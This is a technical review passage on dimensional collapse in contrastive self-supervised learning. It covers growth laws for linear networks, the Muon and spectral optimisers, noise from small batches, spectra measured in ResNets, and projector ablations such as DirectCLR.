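| Imbalance $\kappa$ | Time at which the strong direction reaches 1.0 | Weak direction at that time | Ratio |
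|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 0.011 | 91 |
| 0.02 | 4.49 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 3.91 | 0.022 | 45 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.099 | 10 |

With a large imbalance, the second layer no longer makes the weak direction fall behind, although the weak direction doesn't gain on the strong one either.

Imbalance also matters for ordinary random weights, even very small ones, because scaling down all the weights shrinks $\kappa$ and $s$ by the same factor. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1 in the two layers, $s$ is 0.03 and $\kappa/2$ is 0.04, so the direction starts near the exponential regime whatever the overall scale. A direction whose end-to-end singular value is small because only one of its layers is weak starts well inside that regime. In a random network, $\kappa$ also differs between hidden directions, so their exponential rates differ.

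When the first layer is the stronger one, the imbalance also keeps that layer's singular values at or above $\sqrt{\kappa}$, a bound that Demirel and colleagues derived. The bound holds because $W_1 W_1^T = W_2^T W_2 + \kappa I$ and $W_2^T W_2$ has no negative eigenvalues. In their model, $W_1$ is the encoder, so if the inputs have variance of at least $v$ in every direction, the representation $W_1 x$ has variance of at least $\kappa v$ in every direction. With $\kappa = 0.25$ and $v = 1$, the representation has a standard deviation of at least 0.5 in every direction. Nonlinear networks do not conserve the full balance, so their paper turns the result into a regulariser for them.

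The floor does not prevent collapse in the embedding $W_2 W_1 x$. With $\kappa = 0.25$, a direction can have $\sigma_1 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_2 = 0$, so the representation varies along it but the embedding does not. If the second layer is the stronger one, the floor applies to $W_2$ instead, and $W_1$ can lose a direction, which removes it from both the representation and the embedding. $\kappa$ enters the growth equation for $s$ only as $\kappa^2$, so the embedding's weak directions lag by the same amount whichever layer is stronger.

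In a linear network, the embedding cannot vary in more directions than the representation. A nonlinear projector removes this limit. Demirel and colleagues give the example of a representation $(X, 0)$, where $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a projector that outputs $(X, |X|)$. The representation varies in one direction, while the embedding varies in two uncorrelated directions.

Jing and colleagues varied the depth and activation function of their toy network, but not its balance. The predictions in the table would be easy to check in this network, since only the starting weights need to change.

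### Optimisers that equalise the update

In the aligned two-layer model, the gradient on $W_1$ has the singular value $\sigma_1\sigma_2^2 x$ along each direction, so a weak direction receives a tiny update. The optimiser Muon removes this dependence on the singular values. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, with singular value decomposition $USV^T$, and updates the weights with $UV^T$, which has the same singular directions but singular values that all equal 1. Computing the full decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon approximates $UV^T$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iterations.

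For their theory, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, study a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which computes $UV^T$ exactly and has no momentum. Applied to the aligned contrastive model, it gives

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = 1$$

in every direction with positive $x$. For balanced layers, $ds/dt = 2\sqrt{s}$. In the worked example, the two directions start with layer singular values of 0.316 and 0.1. By the time the strong direction has $s = 1.0$, each layer has gained 0.684 in both directions, and the weak direction has $s = 0.61$. The ratio between them falls from 10 to 1.6, whereas under gradient flow it rises to 91.

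Spectral gradient descent would also remove the stall that can follow when strong directions shrink the gradient. Ordinary updates get smaller as $X$ shrinks, but the spectral update keeps its size as long as the gradient isn't exactly zero. If strong augmentation makes $x$ negative, the singular values fall at rate 1 and reach zero in finite time. Changing the optimiser could therefore distinguish the two causes of collapse proposed by Jing and colleagues, because spectral updates should prevent collapse due to slow growth but hasten collapse due to strong augmentation.

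*Muon^p* (2026) falls between gradient descent and Muon. It raises the singular values of the update to a fractional power $p$, whereas Muon sets them all to 1. In the balanced contrastive model the gradient has singular value $x\sigma^3$, so $d\sigma/dt = (x\sigma^3)^p$, and the relative growth rate of each layer is proportional to $\sigma^{3p-1}$. If the growth law is right, weak directions should catch up when $p$ is below 1/3 and fall further behind when it is above 1/3.

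The measurements in *Muon^p* show the expected tendency, though not for a contrastive loss. During training from scratch, the average effective rank of the weight matrices declined slowly under Muon and much more sharply under *Muon^p*, especially early on.

### Rank under Muon in supervised training

Drawing on earlier proofs, Dragutinović and colleagues compare gradient flow with spectral flow in a two-layer linear network trained on a squared loss. Gradient flow from small weights learns one direction at a time, strongest first, and each takes a time inversely proportional to its target strength. Spectral flow learns all directions at the same speed, so the weakest reach their targets first, and each takes a time proportional to the square root of its target strength. With targets of 4 and 1, gradient flow takes four times as long to learn the weaker direction, while spectral flow takes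 twice as long to learn the stronger one.

They also show that the update rule alone can change the rank of the solution. Their linear network has seven input domains and seven output domains, joined by a shared 64-by-64 layer. Each input domain has its own code for the same four numbers, and the correct output depends only on the number. The training data cover 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain.

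Both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and spectral gradient descent fitted these data perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct outputs for the 35 unseen combinations, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4. The network trained with spectral gradient descent only memorised the combinations it had seen, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank. Since the architecture, data and loss were the same, the low rank must have come from the training path, as Jing and colleagues claim for contrastive learning.

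Larger networks show a similar difference. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) compares the weight matrices of Transformers trained with Muon and Adam over ten random seeds. Under Muon, the singular values were more even from the start of training and hardly varied between seeds. Under Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, their evenness fluctuated during training and depended on the initial weights.

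Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, measured the networks' internal outputs instead. They trained a small vision Transformer (ViT-S) to classify ImageNet photographs and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to predict the next token of text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, and computed the effective rank from squared singular values:

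| Network | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, average over 12 layers | 6.88 | 3.39 | 1.86 |
| GPT-2, average over 12 layers | 16.00 | Not trained | 11.12 |

The averages hide an exception. In layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S, SGD gave a higher effective rank than Muon.

These results fit the growth law, but they could also have another explanation. Ruan and colleagues also prove that Muon reaches a higher effective rank than gradient descent and Adam in a one-layer classifier, which has no second layer to slow the growth of weak directions. In that model, each class has one feature shared with related classes and one of its own. This structure makes the gradient stronger along some directions than others, and Muon evens out the difference. A higher rank under Muon could therefore come from uneven data, from the interaction between layers, or from both.

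The effect of Muon can also be small. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares it with AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, in four-layer networks. With ordinary backpropagation, Muon raised the effective rank of the gradients by only 5–16%, and most of these differences were not statistically significant. With feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights, it raised the rank by 28–154%. The paper concludes that Muon helps methods whose updates have few dimensions without it. The updates of contrastive networks with dimensional collapse might also have few dimensions, but nobody appears to have measured their rank under the two optimisers.

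### Noise from small batches

The equal-speed result assumes an exact gradient, but in practice training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, which adds noise. For plain SGD, this noise has little effect on the order in which the network learns directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) models the noise as random motion whose strength depends on the current weights. Assuming aligned and balanced layers, it derives a separate equation for each direction. The noise along a direction peaks before the network has fully learned that direction, then fades. If the training targets are noise-free, the network ends at the same solution as gradient flow.

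In the experiments, a six-layer linear network still learned its five target directions from strongest to weakest, but took longer to learn each one. The qualitative results also held without alignment or balance. These networks were supervised, but if the result carries over to contrastive learning, replacing gradient flow with plain SGD should delay the weak directions further and leave their order unchanged.

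*From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that Muon responds differently to noise. Along a single aligned direction, the spectral update is just the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1. Noise sometimes flips the sign, so the average update lies between the two. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\nu$, the average update for a gradient $g$ is $\operatorname{erf}(g/(\sqrt{2}\,\nu))$. This is 0.997, close to the full step, when the gradient is three times the noise level, but 0.080 and 0.0080 when it is 0.1 and 0.01 times the noise level. When gradients are small compared with the noise, the average update is again proportional to the gradient, and stronger directions learn faster.

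Jacobs and Burkholz work this out for a supervised linear network with a target strength for each direction. Extending their noise model to the balanced contrastive network changes the starting point, because the end-to-end gradient is $xs$ and vanishes as the direction gets weaker. The average layer update is then proportional to $xs$, and $s$ grows in proportion to $xs^{3/2}$. The gap widens again, though more slowly than under gradient flow. For two directions starting at 0.1 and 0.01 with equal $x$, the four update rules compare as follows:

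| Update rule, two balanced contrastive layers | Growth of $s$ is proportional to | Weak direction when the strong one reaches 1.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | $s^2$ | 0.011 | 91 |
| Spectral descent with noise much larger than the gradient | $s^{3/2}$ | 0.016 | 61 |
| Fractional power $p = 1/3$, no noise | $s$ | 0.10 | 10 |
| Spectral descent, no noise | $s^{1/2}$ | 0.61 | 1.6 |

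Weak directions have the smallest gradients, so their gradients fall below the noise level first. A contrastive network trained with Muon on noisy gradients might therefore still collapse through slow growth, and this would not refute the growth law.

Experiments by Jacobs and Burkholz support the effect of noise to varying degrees. In a low-rank matrix reconstruction task, spectral descent learned the directions in parallel with the full batch and in sequence with small batches. When they trained DeiT-small, a vision Transformer, on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried. The effective rank of the matrix that combines attention queries and keys was about 42% higher with the largest batch than with the smallest. In a 162-million-parameter language model, quadrupling the batch size raised the summed effective rank by only 0.6%, from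 42,928 to 43,182, and by 0.3% when they scaled the learning rate with the batch.

Varying the batch size is a poor way to test the effect of gradient noise in contrastive learning, because it also changes the number of negatives. Averaging gradients over several batches of fixed size would reduce the noise without adding negatives to any one comparison.

### The missing contrastive test

No published work appears to have measured embedding rank under InfoNCE while changing only the optimiser. The closest comparison is in *SigVLP* (2026), which trains a model to match CT scans with text using a sigmoid loss, a relative of InfoNCE that scores each pair separately. Training loss was steadier with Muon than with AdamW, and heat maps of the similarity between 50 scans and their texts showed cleaner matches. Neither result measures embedding rank, and a network can separate different inputs using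 only a few dimensions, as the square and tetrahedron examples showed.

Shan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MuonRec*, credit Muon with preventing collapse into a few dominant directions in recommender models, which predict the next item a user will choose. They support this only indirectly, with ranking scores and training speed. Muon converged in 32.4% fewer steps on average. For one model, TIGER, it improved a standard ranking score by 53.6% on office product data but by only 0.7% on industrial product data. They also trained the item embeddings and output layers with Adam, so Muon did not act on these directly.

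The large contrastive runs of Jing and colleagues do not settle the matter either, because they used LARS. LARS sets one step size per layer, which leaves the ratios between the singular values of an update unchanged, so a weak direction remains as disadvantaged as before within its layer.

Manna and colleagues add a penalty to SimCLR that pushes the singular values of the last layer's weights towards equality. They report less collapse when training without a projector. But the penalty changes the loss, so it would favour more equal singular values even if slow growth had played no part in the collapse.

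A direct test could train the 16-by-16 network from the same initial weights with gradient descent and with spectral descent, then compare the spectra of the weights and embeddings at equal loss. Comparing them after equal numbers of steps would be misleading because Muon often trains faster. Repeating the test on SimCLR would require a fixed batch size and augmentations. A rise in rank under spectral descent would support slow growth as a cause of the collapse, but it could also reflect uneven data, given the one-layer result of Ruan and colleagues.

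### Collapse from large learning rates

The growth law describes infinitely small steps. Large steps can produce collapse by another route, even without weight matrices or augmentation. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, placed 50 random embeddings in a 50-dimensional space and updated them directly by gradient descent on InfoNCE, with a temperature of 0.1. The two views of each input were identical from the start, so only the repulsion between different inputs acted on the embeddings.

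At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the embeddings spread out and their singular values became more even. At a learning rate of 1, they collapsed onto a one-dimensional subspace, and their mean moved far from its starting point.

To explain this, Li and colleagues first prove that the gradient of InfoNCE with cosine similarity is zero whenever all embeddings lie on one line through the origin. Cosine similarity is then 1 or −1 for every pair, and a small sideways movement does not change it to first order. Such a configuration is stationary but not necessarily stable. When several inputs share a point, repulsion amplifies any slight separation between them, so small steps tend to lead away from the configuration.

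Large steps can lead towards it because every embedding moves away from roughly the same place, the average of the others. If the step is too long, all the embeddings overshoot in the same direction. Li and colleagues bound the length of the mean embedding $\mu$ after one step of size $\eta$:

$$|\mu_1| \leq \left|1 - \frac{2\eta}{\tau}\right| \cdot \frac{2}{m^2} \cdot \frac{n}{1+n}\,|\mu_0|$$

where $m$ is the length of the shortest embedding before normalisation and $n$ is the number of negatives. At $\tau = 0.1$, the expression inside the bars is 0.8 for a learning rate of 0.01, −1 for 0.1 and −19 for 1. The negative sign means that the mean flips to the opposite side. At the highest rate it can also grow many times longer, and the differences between embeddings become small beside it.

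The bound gives a range of safe learning rates centred on $\tau/2$, here 0.05. It should be read as a condition under which a single step cannot lengthen the mean. An upper bound cannot establish Li and colleagues' claim that training outside this range inevitably collapses. With 49 negatives and embeddings of length 1, the range runs from 0.024 to 0.076, which excludes two learning rates that worked in the simulation. Longer embeddings widen the range.

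In the simulation, large steps cause collapse, a possibility that Ziyin and colleagues left open. The simulation does not give a threshold for practical networks, whose learning rates apply to weights. SimCLR's learning rate of 4.8 is larger than any in the simulation, but the numbers are not comparable because LARS rescales SimCLR's rate for each layer.

The spectrum can help distinguish the two kinds of collapse. Overshooting leaves one dominant direction and a large shared mean, whereas slow growth leaves a range of strengths that depends on the initial weights and the data. A covariance spectrum alone could miss overshooting, because computing it subtracts the shared mean, which is the clearest sign of overshooting.

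## Singular value spectra of trained networks

Full-size contrastive networks violate most of the assumptions behind the growth law. They contain activation functions, batch normalisation and skip connections, and they train with momentum, weight decay and normalised embeddings. Their spectra still show whether collapse occurs and in which layer, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause, because several faults can produce the same spectrum.

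### SimCLR on ImageNet

Jing and colleagues published the best-known spectra. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs, using a ResNet-50 encoder with 2,048 outputs and a two-layer projector, and found that some of the 128 embedding dimensions were almost unused.

*Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* compares the 2,048-dimensional representations of two networks, one trained with a projector and one without. The representation collapsed only in the network without a projector, which reached 51.5% linear probe accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the other network. The loss acts directly on the representation when there is no projector, whereas in the network with a projector it acts on the embedding, which also collapsed.

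The collapse is too strong to be caused by using too few images. If outputs have variance 1 in all $D$ directions, the variances measured on $N$ random samples still range from roughly $(1 - \sqrt{D/N})^2$ to $(1 + \sqrt{D/N})^2$. For 2,048 dimensions and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the range is 0.64 to 1.45, so sampling alone would not produce variances near zero.

The linear theory suggests that the representation behind a projector should collapse. In a linear network with exactly balanced layers, $W_1W_1^T = W_2^TW_2$ for every adjacent pair, so adjacent layers have the same rank. If the last layer has 128 outputs, every layer has rank at most 128, so the representation can vary in at most 128 of its 2,048 directions, whatever the data. Jing and colleagues found no collapse in the representation, so a ResNet-50 with a projector must be far from a balanced linear network.

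These spectra also come only from the end of training. Like the final spectra of the 16-by-16 networks, they therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of training from the effect of the starting weights.

### Rank that rises in steps

Simon and colleagues tracked the spectrum while training ResNet-50 encoders with projectors on STL-10, a collection of small, mostly unlabelled photographs. They used SimCLR, Barlow Twins and VICReg. VICReg has no negative pairs and instead penalises output coordinates that vary too little or vary together.

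They ran each method twice, once with the usual initial weights and learning rate, and once with all the initial weights multiplied by a small factor. They shrank the weights to bring out the steps that their solved linear model predicts. For SimCLR, they also cut the learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 in the run with smaller weights.

| Method | Optimiser | Epochs | Batch size | Factor on initial weights | Steps at ordinary initialisation |
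|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | SGD | 320 | 256 | 0.087 | Clearest, visible even in the loss |
| Barlow Twins | LARS | 320 | 64 | 0.093 | Perhaps a few directions at a time |
| VICReg | LARS | 500 | 256 | 0.133 | Perhaps a few directions at a time |

When trained from small initial weights, all three methods showed the predicted pattern, in which the loss fell in steps and one more eigenvalue of the embeddings rose from near zero at each step. In a summary for general readers, Simon and colleagues plot the Barlow Twins embeddings along their three strongest directions. The points start out together, spread along a curve, and then spread over a surface. The first directions to appear sometimes encoded simple properties, such as the hue and saturation of an image's average colour. Starting from smaller weights lowered probe accuracy by only a few percentage points, so training still worked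 reasonably well.

With ordinary initialisation, the eigenvalues no longer all start out small, and the steps are less distinct. The eigenvalues still formed two groups, one that had grown and one that had not, with few values in between. As training went on, eigenvalues moved from the lower group to the upper one. Simon and colleagues were surprised that SimCLR showed this more clearly than the other two methods, and they invited others to replicate the result. They did not immediately see steps with BYOL, which trains a network to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself.

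These results support the view that weak directions grow later than strong ones. Many eigenvalues were still small near the end of the ordinary runs, so a spectrum taken then would look collapsed even though directions were still joining the upper group. Simon and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training is slow because these directions take time to grow. The runs do not show that every small eigenvalue would eventually have grown, and the 100-epoch ImageNet spectra of Jing and colleagues could contain both directions that would have grown with more training and directions that would not.

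One-layer and two-layer models can both learn directions in sequence, so the steps are not enough to identify the growth law. The shape of each rise is more informative. With a constant $x$, every tenfold increase in $s$ takes equally long in a one-layer contrastive network, but with two balanced layers each takes a tenth as long as the one before. On a plot of $\log s$ against time, the one-layer curve is straight until it saturates, and the two-layer curve bends upwards.

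Exponential growth and the two-layer law also predict different gaps between the two groups of eigenvalues. If eigenvalues grow exponentially at a range of speeds, they should be spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic axis. Under the two-layer law, they pass quickly through intermediate values, so a gap on a logarithmic axis would favour that law, while a gap on a linear axis would fit both.

Another test would be to shrink the initial weights so that every end-to-end singular value starts at half its size. This should lengthen the delays only slightly under the one-layer law, but roughly double them under the two-layer law. Simon and colleagues chose their scale factors to make the steps clear without slowing training too much, which confirms that smaller weights slow training but does not show by how much.

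They did not plot theoretical curves for the ResNets because predictions from each network's initial kernel agreed poorly with the results, though the kernel after training did better. In separate runs with 50 output dimensions, they used the trained kernel to predict which functions of the images the embeddings would contain, and measured the overlap between the predicted and actual subspaces, where 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.52 for SimCLR, 0.62 for Barlow Twins and 0.59 for VICReg, against 0.025 for random subspaces. The data and the architecture therefore determine much of what the network learns, as in their one-layer model. But the trained kernel is only available after training, so it can't be used to predict the order of learning in advance.

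Most studies of other networks track only effective rank, which gives a coarser view of the spectrum. *Far from the Crowd* (2026) tracked it for MoCo v2, a contrastive method that draws its negatives from a stored queue of earlier embeddings. On satellite images, the rank of the ordinary encoder rose slowly throughout training. Two curricula, which control which images the network sees at each stage, raised it much faster, and the ordinary run did not catch up in the same number of epochs. Rank climbed almost without interruption under the curriculum based on how well each image compresses, but levelled off under the one based on geographic isolation. All three runs used the same loss, so a low rank at the end of a run can depend on the order of the data.

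Even if individual steps occurred, curves like these would not show them. Averaging over runs, as *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* does with five seeds, blurs the steps further because they may not coincide across runs.

### Where in the network the collapse occurs

Manna and colleagues compared the spectra of the last two encoder layers. They trained SimCLR for 200 epochs, with and without a projector, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without a projector, the spectrum of the last layer collapsed on all three datasets. The spectrum of the second-to-last layer was almost the same with and without a projector.

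When a projector was present, the small eigenvalues appeared in its last layer instead of the encoder's. Manna and colleagues conclude that collapse occurs in whichever layer feeds the loss, so without a projector, the encoder's last layer acts as one. This matches what Jing and colleagues saw on ImageNet, and also shows that the collapse hardly reaches the layer before the one that feeds the loss.

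The linear theory predicts a more gradual change. When the two layers are balanced, a direction with end-to-end singular value $s$ has singular value $\sqrt{s}$ in each layer. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the variances of a direction with $s = 1$ and one with $s = 0.01$ differ by a factor of 10,000 at the output and 100 at the hidden layer. On a logarithmic plot, the gap at the hidden layer should therefore be half the gap at the output, and easy to see.

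Unbalanced layers fit the observation better. If the first layer is stronger by $\kappa = 0.25$ in every direction, the hidden variances of the same two directions are 1.13 and 0.25. They differ by a factor of only 4.5, while the outputs still differ by a factor of 10,000. But in this regime the weak direction grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the second layer no longer makes it fall further behind. A collapse confined to the last layer is therefore hard to explain mainly by slow growth between balanced layers. Slow growth is still possible, because the weak directions may have started weak in the last layer alone.

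The small-weight runs of Simon and colleagues seem to show the opposite. The eigenvalues of the hidden representations rose in steps at the same time as those of the embeddings, as one would expect if adjacent layers grow together. The scale of the initial weights may explain the difference. With small initial weights, the hidden layers have to develop their variation during training. An encoder randomly initialised at the usual scale probably varies in many directions from the start, and the loss may leave most of those directions unchanged. Nobody seems to have compared the two scales using the same layer-by-layer measurements.

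Manna and colleagues also found that, in the CIFAR networks trained without a projector, some filters (the sets of weights that each produce one output channel) in the last encoder layer had lengths close to zero. They think these near-zero filters cause the collapsed directions, but the link is weak.

The lengths of a weight matrix's filters do not determine its singular values. For example, two identical filters of length 1 give singular values of 1.41 and 0, so a matrix can lose a direction even if none of its filters are short. A short filter also does not necessarily produce a weak output. In a ResNet, batch normalisation rescales each channel after the convolution, and a skip connection adds the block's input to its output. Even if the last filter of a block were zero, its channel would still carry the input from the skip connection. Manna and colleagues omit normalisation, skip connections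 and activation functions from their analysis, although their experiments include all three.

Weight spectra and feature spectra can also differ. He, Du and Ma (2024), in *Preventing Dimensional Collapse in Self-Supervised Learning via Orthogonality Regularization*, trained a ResNet-18 with BYOL on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and measured both spectra at four depths. The deepest of the four convolutions had the most uneven weight spectrum, and the representation had the most uneven feature spectrum. Adding VICReg's penalties on the network's output made the feature spectra more even but sped up the collapse of the weights.

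BYOL has layers between the encoder and the loss, so these results do not fully fit the rule that only the layer feeding the loss is affected. The difference may come from BYOL's lack of negatives or from the longer training. Some of the feature spectra were also computed from few samples. He and colleagues used 4,096 test images, and with that many samples of the 3,072-dimensional inputs, even data with a variance of 1 in every direction would give eigenvalues from about 0.02 to 3.5.

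A network's deepest layers do not always have the lowest rank. *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (2024) measured HuBERT, a speech model that learns by predicting cluster labels for masked audio. After about 10,000 steps, the average effective rank was 158 at layer 0, 229 at layer 3, 261 at layer 6 and 290 at layer 9. Rank rose throughout training, fastest at the start, and layer 9 ended at 441 in one configuration and 608 in another. HuBERT's loss does not pull two views together or push inputs apart, so collapse may concentrate near the output only under losses that compare embeddings directly.

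### One spectrum, several causes

Manna and colleagues use linear algebra to show why a small eigenvalue at the output does not reveal its cause. Take two linear layers, $h = W_2W_1x$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the inputs. The output variance along a unit vector $u$ is

$$\lambda = u^T W_2 W_1 \Sigma W_1^T W_2^T u = q^T \Sigma\, q, \qquad q = W_1^T W_2^T u$$

The vector $q$ is the input pattern to which the output direction $u$ responds. The variance $\lambda$ can be small for any of these reasons:

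- **Shrunken weights.** $W_2^T u$ is short, because the second layer barely produces any output along $u$.
- **Misaligned layers.** $W_2^T u$ has a normal length, but it points to hidden directions that the first layer does not use, so multiplying by $W_1^T$ makes it short.
- **Low-variance inputs.** $q$ has a normal length, but the inputs hardly vary along it.

If the inputs vary well in every direction, the last possibility is ruled out. The variance $\lambda$ lies between $|q|^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ and $|q|^2$ times the largest, so $\lambda$ can vanish only if $q$ does, and the cause must be in the weights. Features inside real networks seldom vary well in every direction. Manna and colleagues report that the variance of the features entering the last layer is itself quite uneven across directions.

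All of the following networks produce outputs with variances 1 and 0.01:

| Cause | Input variances | Singular values of $W_1$ | Singular values of $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken second layer | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 |
| Slow growth in balanced layers | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.32 | 1 and 0.32 |
| Misaligned layers | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Low-variance inputs | 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

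The misaligned case needs a hidden layer with three units. The first layer copies its two inputs into the first two units and leaves the third at zero. The second layer computes one output from the first unit and the other as 0.1 times the second unit plus 0.995 times the third. Neither layer has a small singular value, but most of the second output's weight is on the third unit, which is always zero.

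Misalignment can cause collapse only if the first layer leaves some hidden directions weak or unused. Manna and colleagues say that this can happen even when the first layer has full rank and similar singular values, which is true in the example because that layer has more outputs than inputs. If $W_1$ is square and all its singular values are near 1, multiplying by $W_1^T$ barely changes the length of any vector, and misalignment has no effect. Each block in the last stage of ResNet-50 expands 512 channels to 2,048, so misalignment could cause collapse there.

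Misalignment is also the cause least consistent with the growth law, which assumes that strong output directions of one layer feed strong input directions of the next. A collapsed spectrum from misaligned layers would appear to support Jing and colleagues' account, but the misalignment would contradict one of its assumptions.

The final weights alone do not show why a singular value is small. A value of 0.1 at the end of training may have started at 0.09 and hardly grown, as the slow-growth explanation predicts. It may instead have started at 1 and shrunk because strong augmentation made its growth rate negative or weight decay outweighed the gradient. Manna and colleagues leave the cause of collapse for future work.

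### Measuring the cause during training

Separating these explanations would require recording the weights of adjacent layers throughout training, along with the covariance of the features that enter them. If the cause is slow growth in balanced layers, small singular values should rise together in both layers, at a relative rate that increases with their size. If the cause is strong augmentation, singular values should fall along directions in which two views of an image differ more than two images do. If the inputs are the cause, the variance should already be low before the first of the two layers, and the weights need not be small. Detecting misalignment also requires the alignment matrix $V_2^TU_1$, because misalignment does not show up in either layer's singular values.

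The growth law predicts that, on a plot of $\log(ds/dt)$ against $\log s$, directions with the same $x$ lie on a line of slope 1 for a single layer and slope 2 for two balanced layers. For two unbalanced layers, the slope should be near 1 at small $s$ and rise towards 2 as $s$ grows. Since $x$ will differ between directions, the analysis would also have to estimate the growth matrix at the input of the pair and divide out its effect.

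The conservation law does not apply to the last convolution and the projector in an ordinary ResNet, because batch normalisation, a skip connection, an activation function and an averaging step sit between them. Two consecutive linear layers would be cleaner, and they could be placed at the end of the projector without changing the encoder's architecture. The conservation law would then hold for this pair even while the encoder's weights change, provided that training approximates gradient flow without weight decay. Normalising the embeddings would preserve the conservation law but change the growth law, so a run without normalisation would be the closer test.

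No published study appears to have tracked the singular values of the weights during the training of a full-size contrastive network. Simon and colleagues tracked the eigenvalues of the outputs, but not the singular values of the weights. A study by He and colleagues measured the singular values of the weights in several layers, but only after training, and it used BYOL, which is not a contrastive method.

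The closest match is a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, which tracks the singular values of weight matrices throughout training in convolutional networks, U-Nets (which process images at several resolutions), recurrent networks and Transformers. The largest singular values grew disproportionately, and their singular vectors settled well before training ended. This pattern resembles the widening gap between strong and weak directions in the two-layer model, but the tasks were not contrastive. Neighbouring layers were also only weakly aligned, so the strong directions may have grown faster because of the data, without reinforcement from matching directions in the next layer.

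## Experiments that remove or alter the projector

Several causes can produce the same final spectrum, so a stronger test is to change one part of the network and train it again. Researchers have most often changed the projector. Without it, SimCLR's representation collapses and its linear probe accuracy on ImageNet drops by 15 points. Jing and colleagues used their theory to work out which properties of a projector matter, then tried simpler projectors with only those properties.

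### What the theory predicts for a linear projector

Let $W_1$ be the last layer of the encoder and $W_2 = U_2S_2V_2^T$ a linear projector after it. $U_2$ rotates the embeddings without changing distances or angles, so it doesn't affect the loss. $V_2$ determines which hidden directions the projector stretches, but by the alignment theorem, training turns the output directions of $W_1$ until they match $V_2$. Jing and colleagues therefore conclude that only the singular values in $S_2$ matter, so a linear projector need only be diagonal.

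They also claim that the projector only needs to be low-rank. Under the growth law, the small singular values of $S_2$ fall far behind the large ones, so training makes the projector low-rank anyway, and it can be initialized as a low-rank matrix.

If the projector stays fixed during training, the claim about diagonal matrices doesn't depend on the alignment theorem. Under Gaussian initialisation, the encoder's last layer is as likely to start at $V_2^TW_1$ as at $W_1$. With plain gradient descent, a linear encoder layer therefore trains equally well, on average, whether it is followed by $S_2V_2^T$ or by $S_2$ alone, even if the layers never align. Testing the alignment theorem requires a trainable projector.

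### DirectCLR and the residual connection

DirectCLR, which Jing and colleagues built on these two claims, replaces the trainable projector with a fixed diagonal matrix with $d_0$ ones followed by zeros. Multiplying by this matrix keeps the first $d_0$ of the representation's 2,048 numbers and drops the rest. DirectCLR scales the vector of kept numbers to length 1 and applies InfoNCE. Later tasks use all 2,048 numbers.

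In a linear network, the effect follows from the gradient $dW_1/dt = W_2^TW_2W_1X$. The first $d_0$ rows of $W_1$ obey the one-layer law, so the second layer no longer widens the gap between their strong and weak directions. The other rows get no gradient and keep their random starting values, so their coordinates still vary but are only random mixtures of the features from the layer below.

A ResNet does better than this because of its skip connections. The last block computes $r = h + F(h)$, followed by a ReLU, where $h$ is the block's input and $F$ is a stack of convolutions. The loss sends gradients back through only the first $d_0$ channels of $r$, but the convolutions in $F$ mix the channels, so the gradient reaches all 2,048 channels of $h$. The skip connection then adds these trained channels to $r$, including the ones outside the slice.

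A linear probe on the slice alone reached 47.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 62.7% for the whole representation, so the channels that the loss never acted on directly added almost 15 points. The slice also did worse than the representation of a SimCLR network without a projector, which scored 51.5%.

DirectCLR thus has a projector inside its encoder. The last block and the slice together form a nonlinear map from $h$ to the numbers that enter the loss, and $h$ serves as the representation. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that DirectCLR still relies on the mechanism of a nonlinear projector, and that their theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, likewise attribute most of DirectCLR's success to the residual connection.

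### The ImageNet ablations

Jing and colleagues trained every version the same way as their other ImageNet networks. The accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but the differences between them are still relevant to the theory.

| Projector during training | Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Orthogonal (all singular values 1) | 52.2% |
| Trainable diagonal | 60.2% |
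| Trainable linear | 61.1% |
| Fixed low-rank | 62.3% |
| Fixed low-rank diagonal (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5% |
| New random slice at every step | 43.0% |

The orthogonal projector gives a rough estimate of the noise. A square orthogonal matrix leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the training loss is exactly the same as without a projector, and the 0.7-point difference between the two results must come from chance or numerical details. The linear projectors that beat the orthogonal one differ from one another by at most 2.5 points, which is too little to rank them with confidence. Their lead of about 9 to 11 points over no projector is much more reliable.

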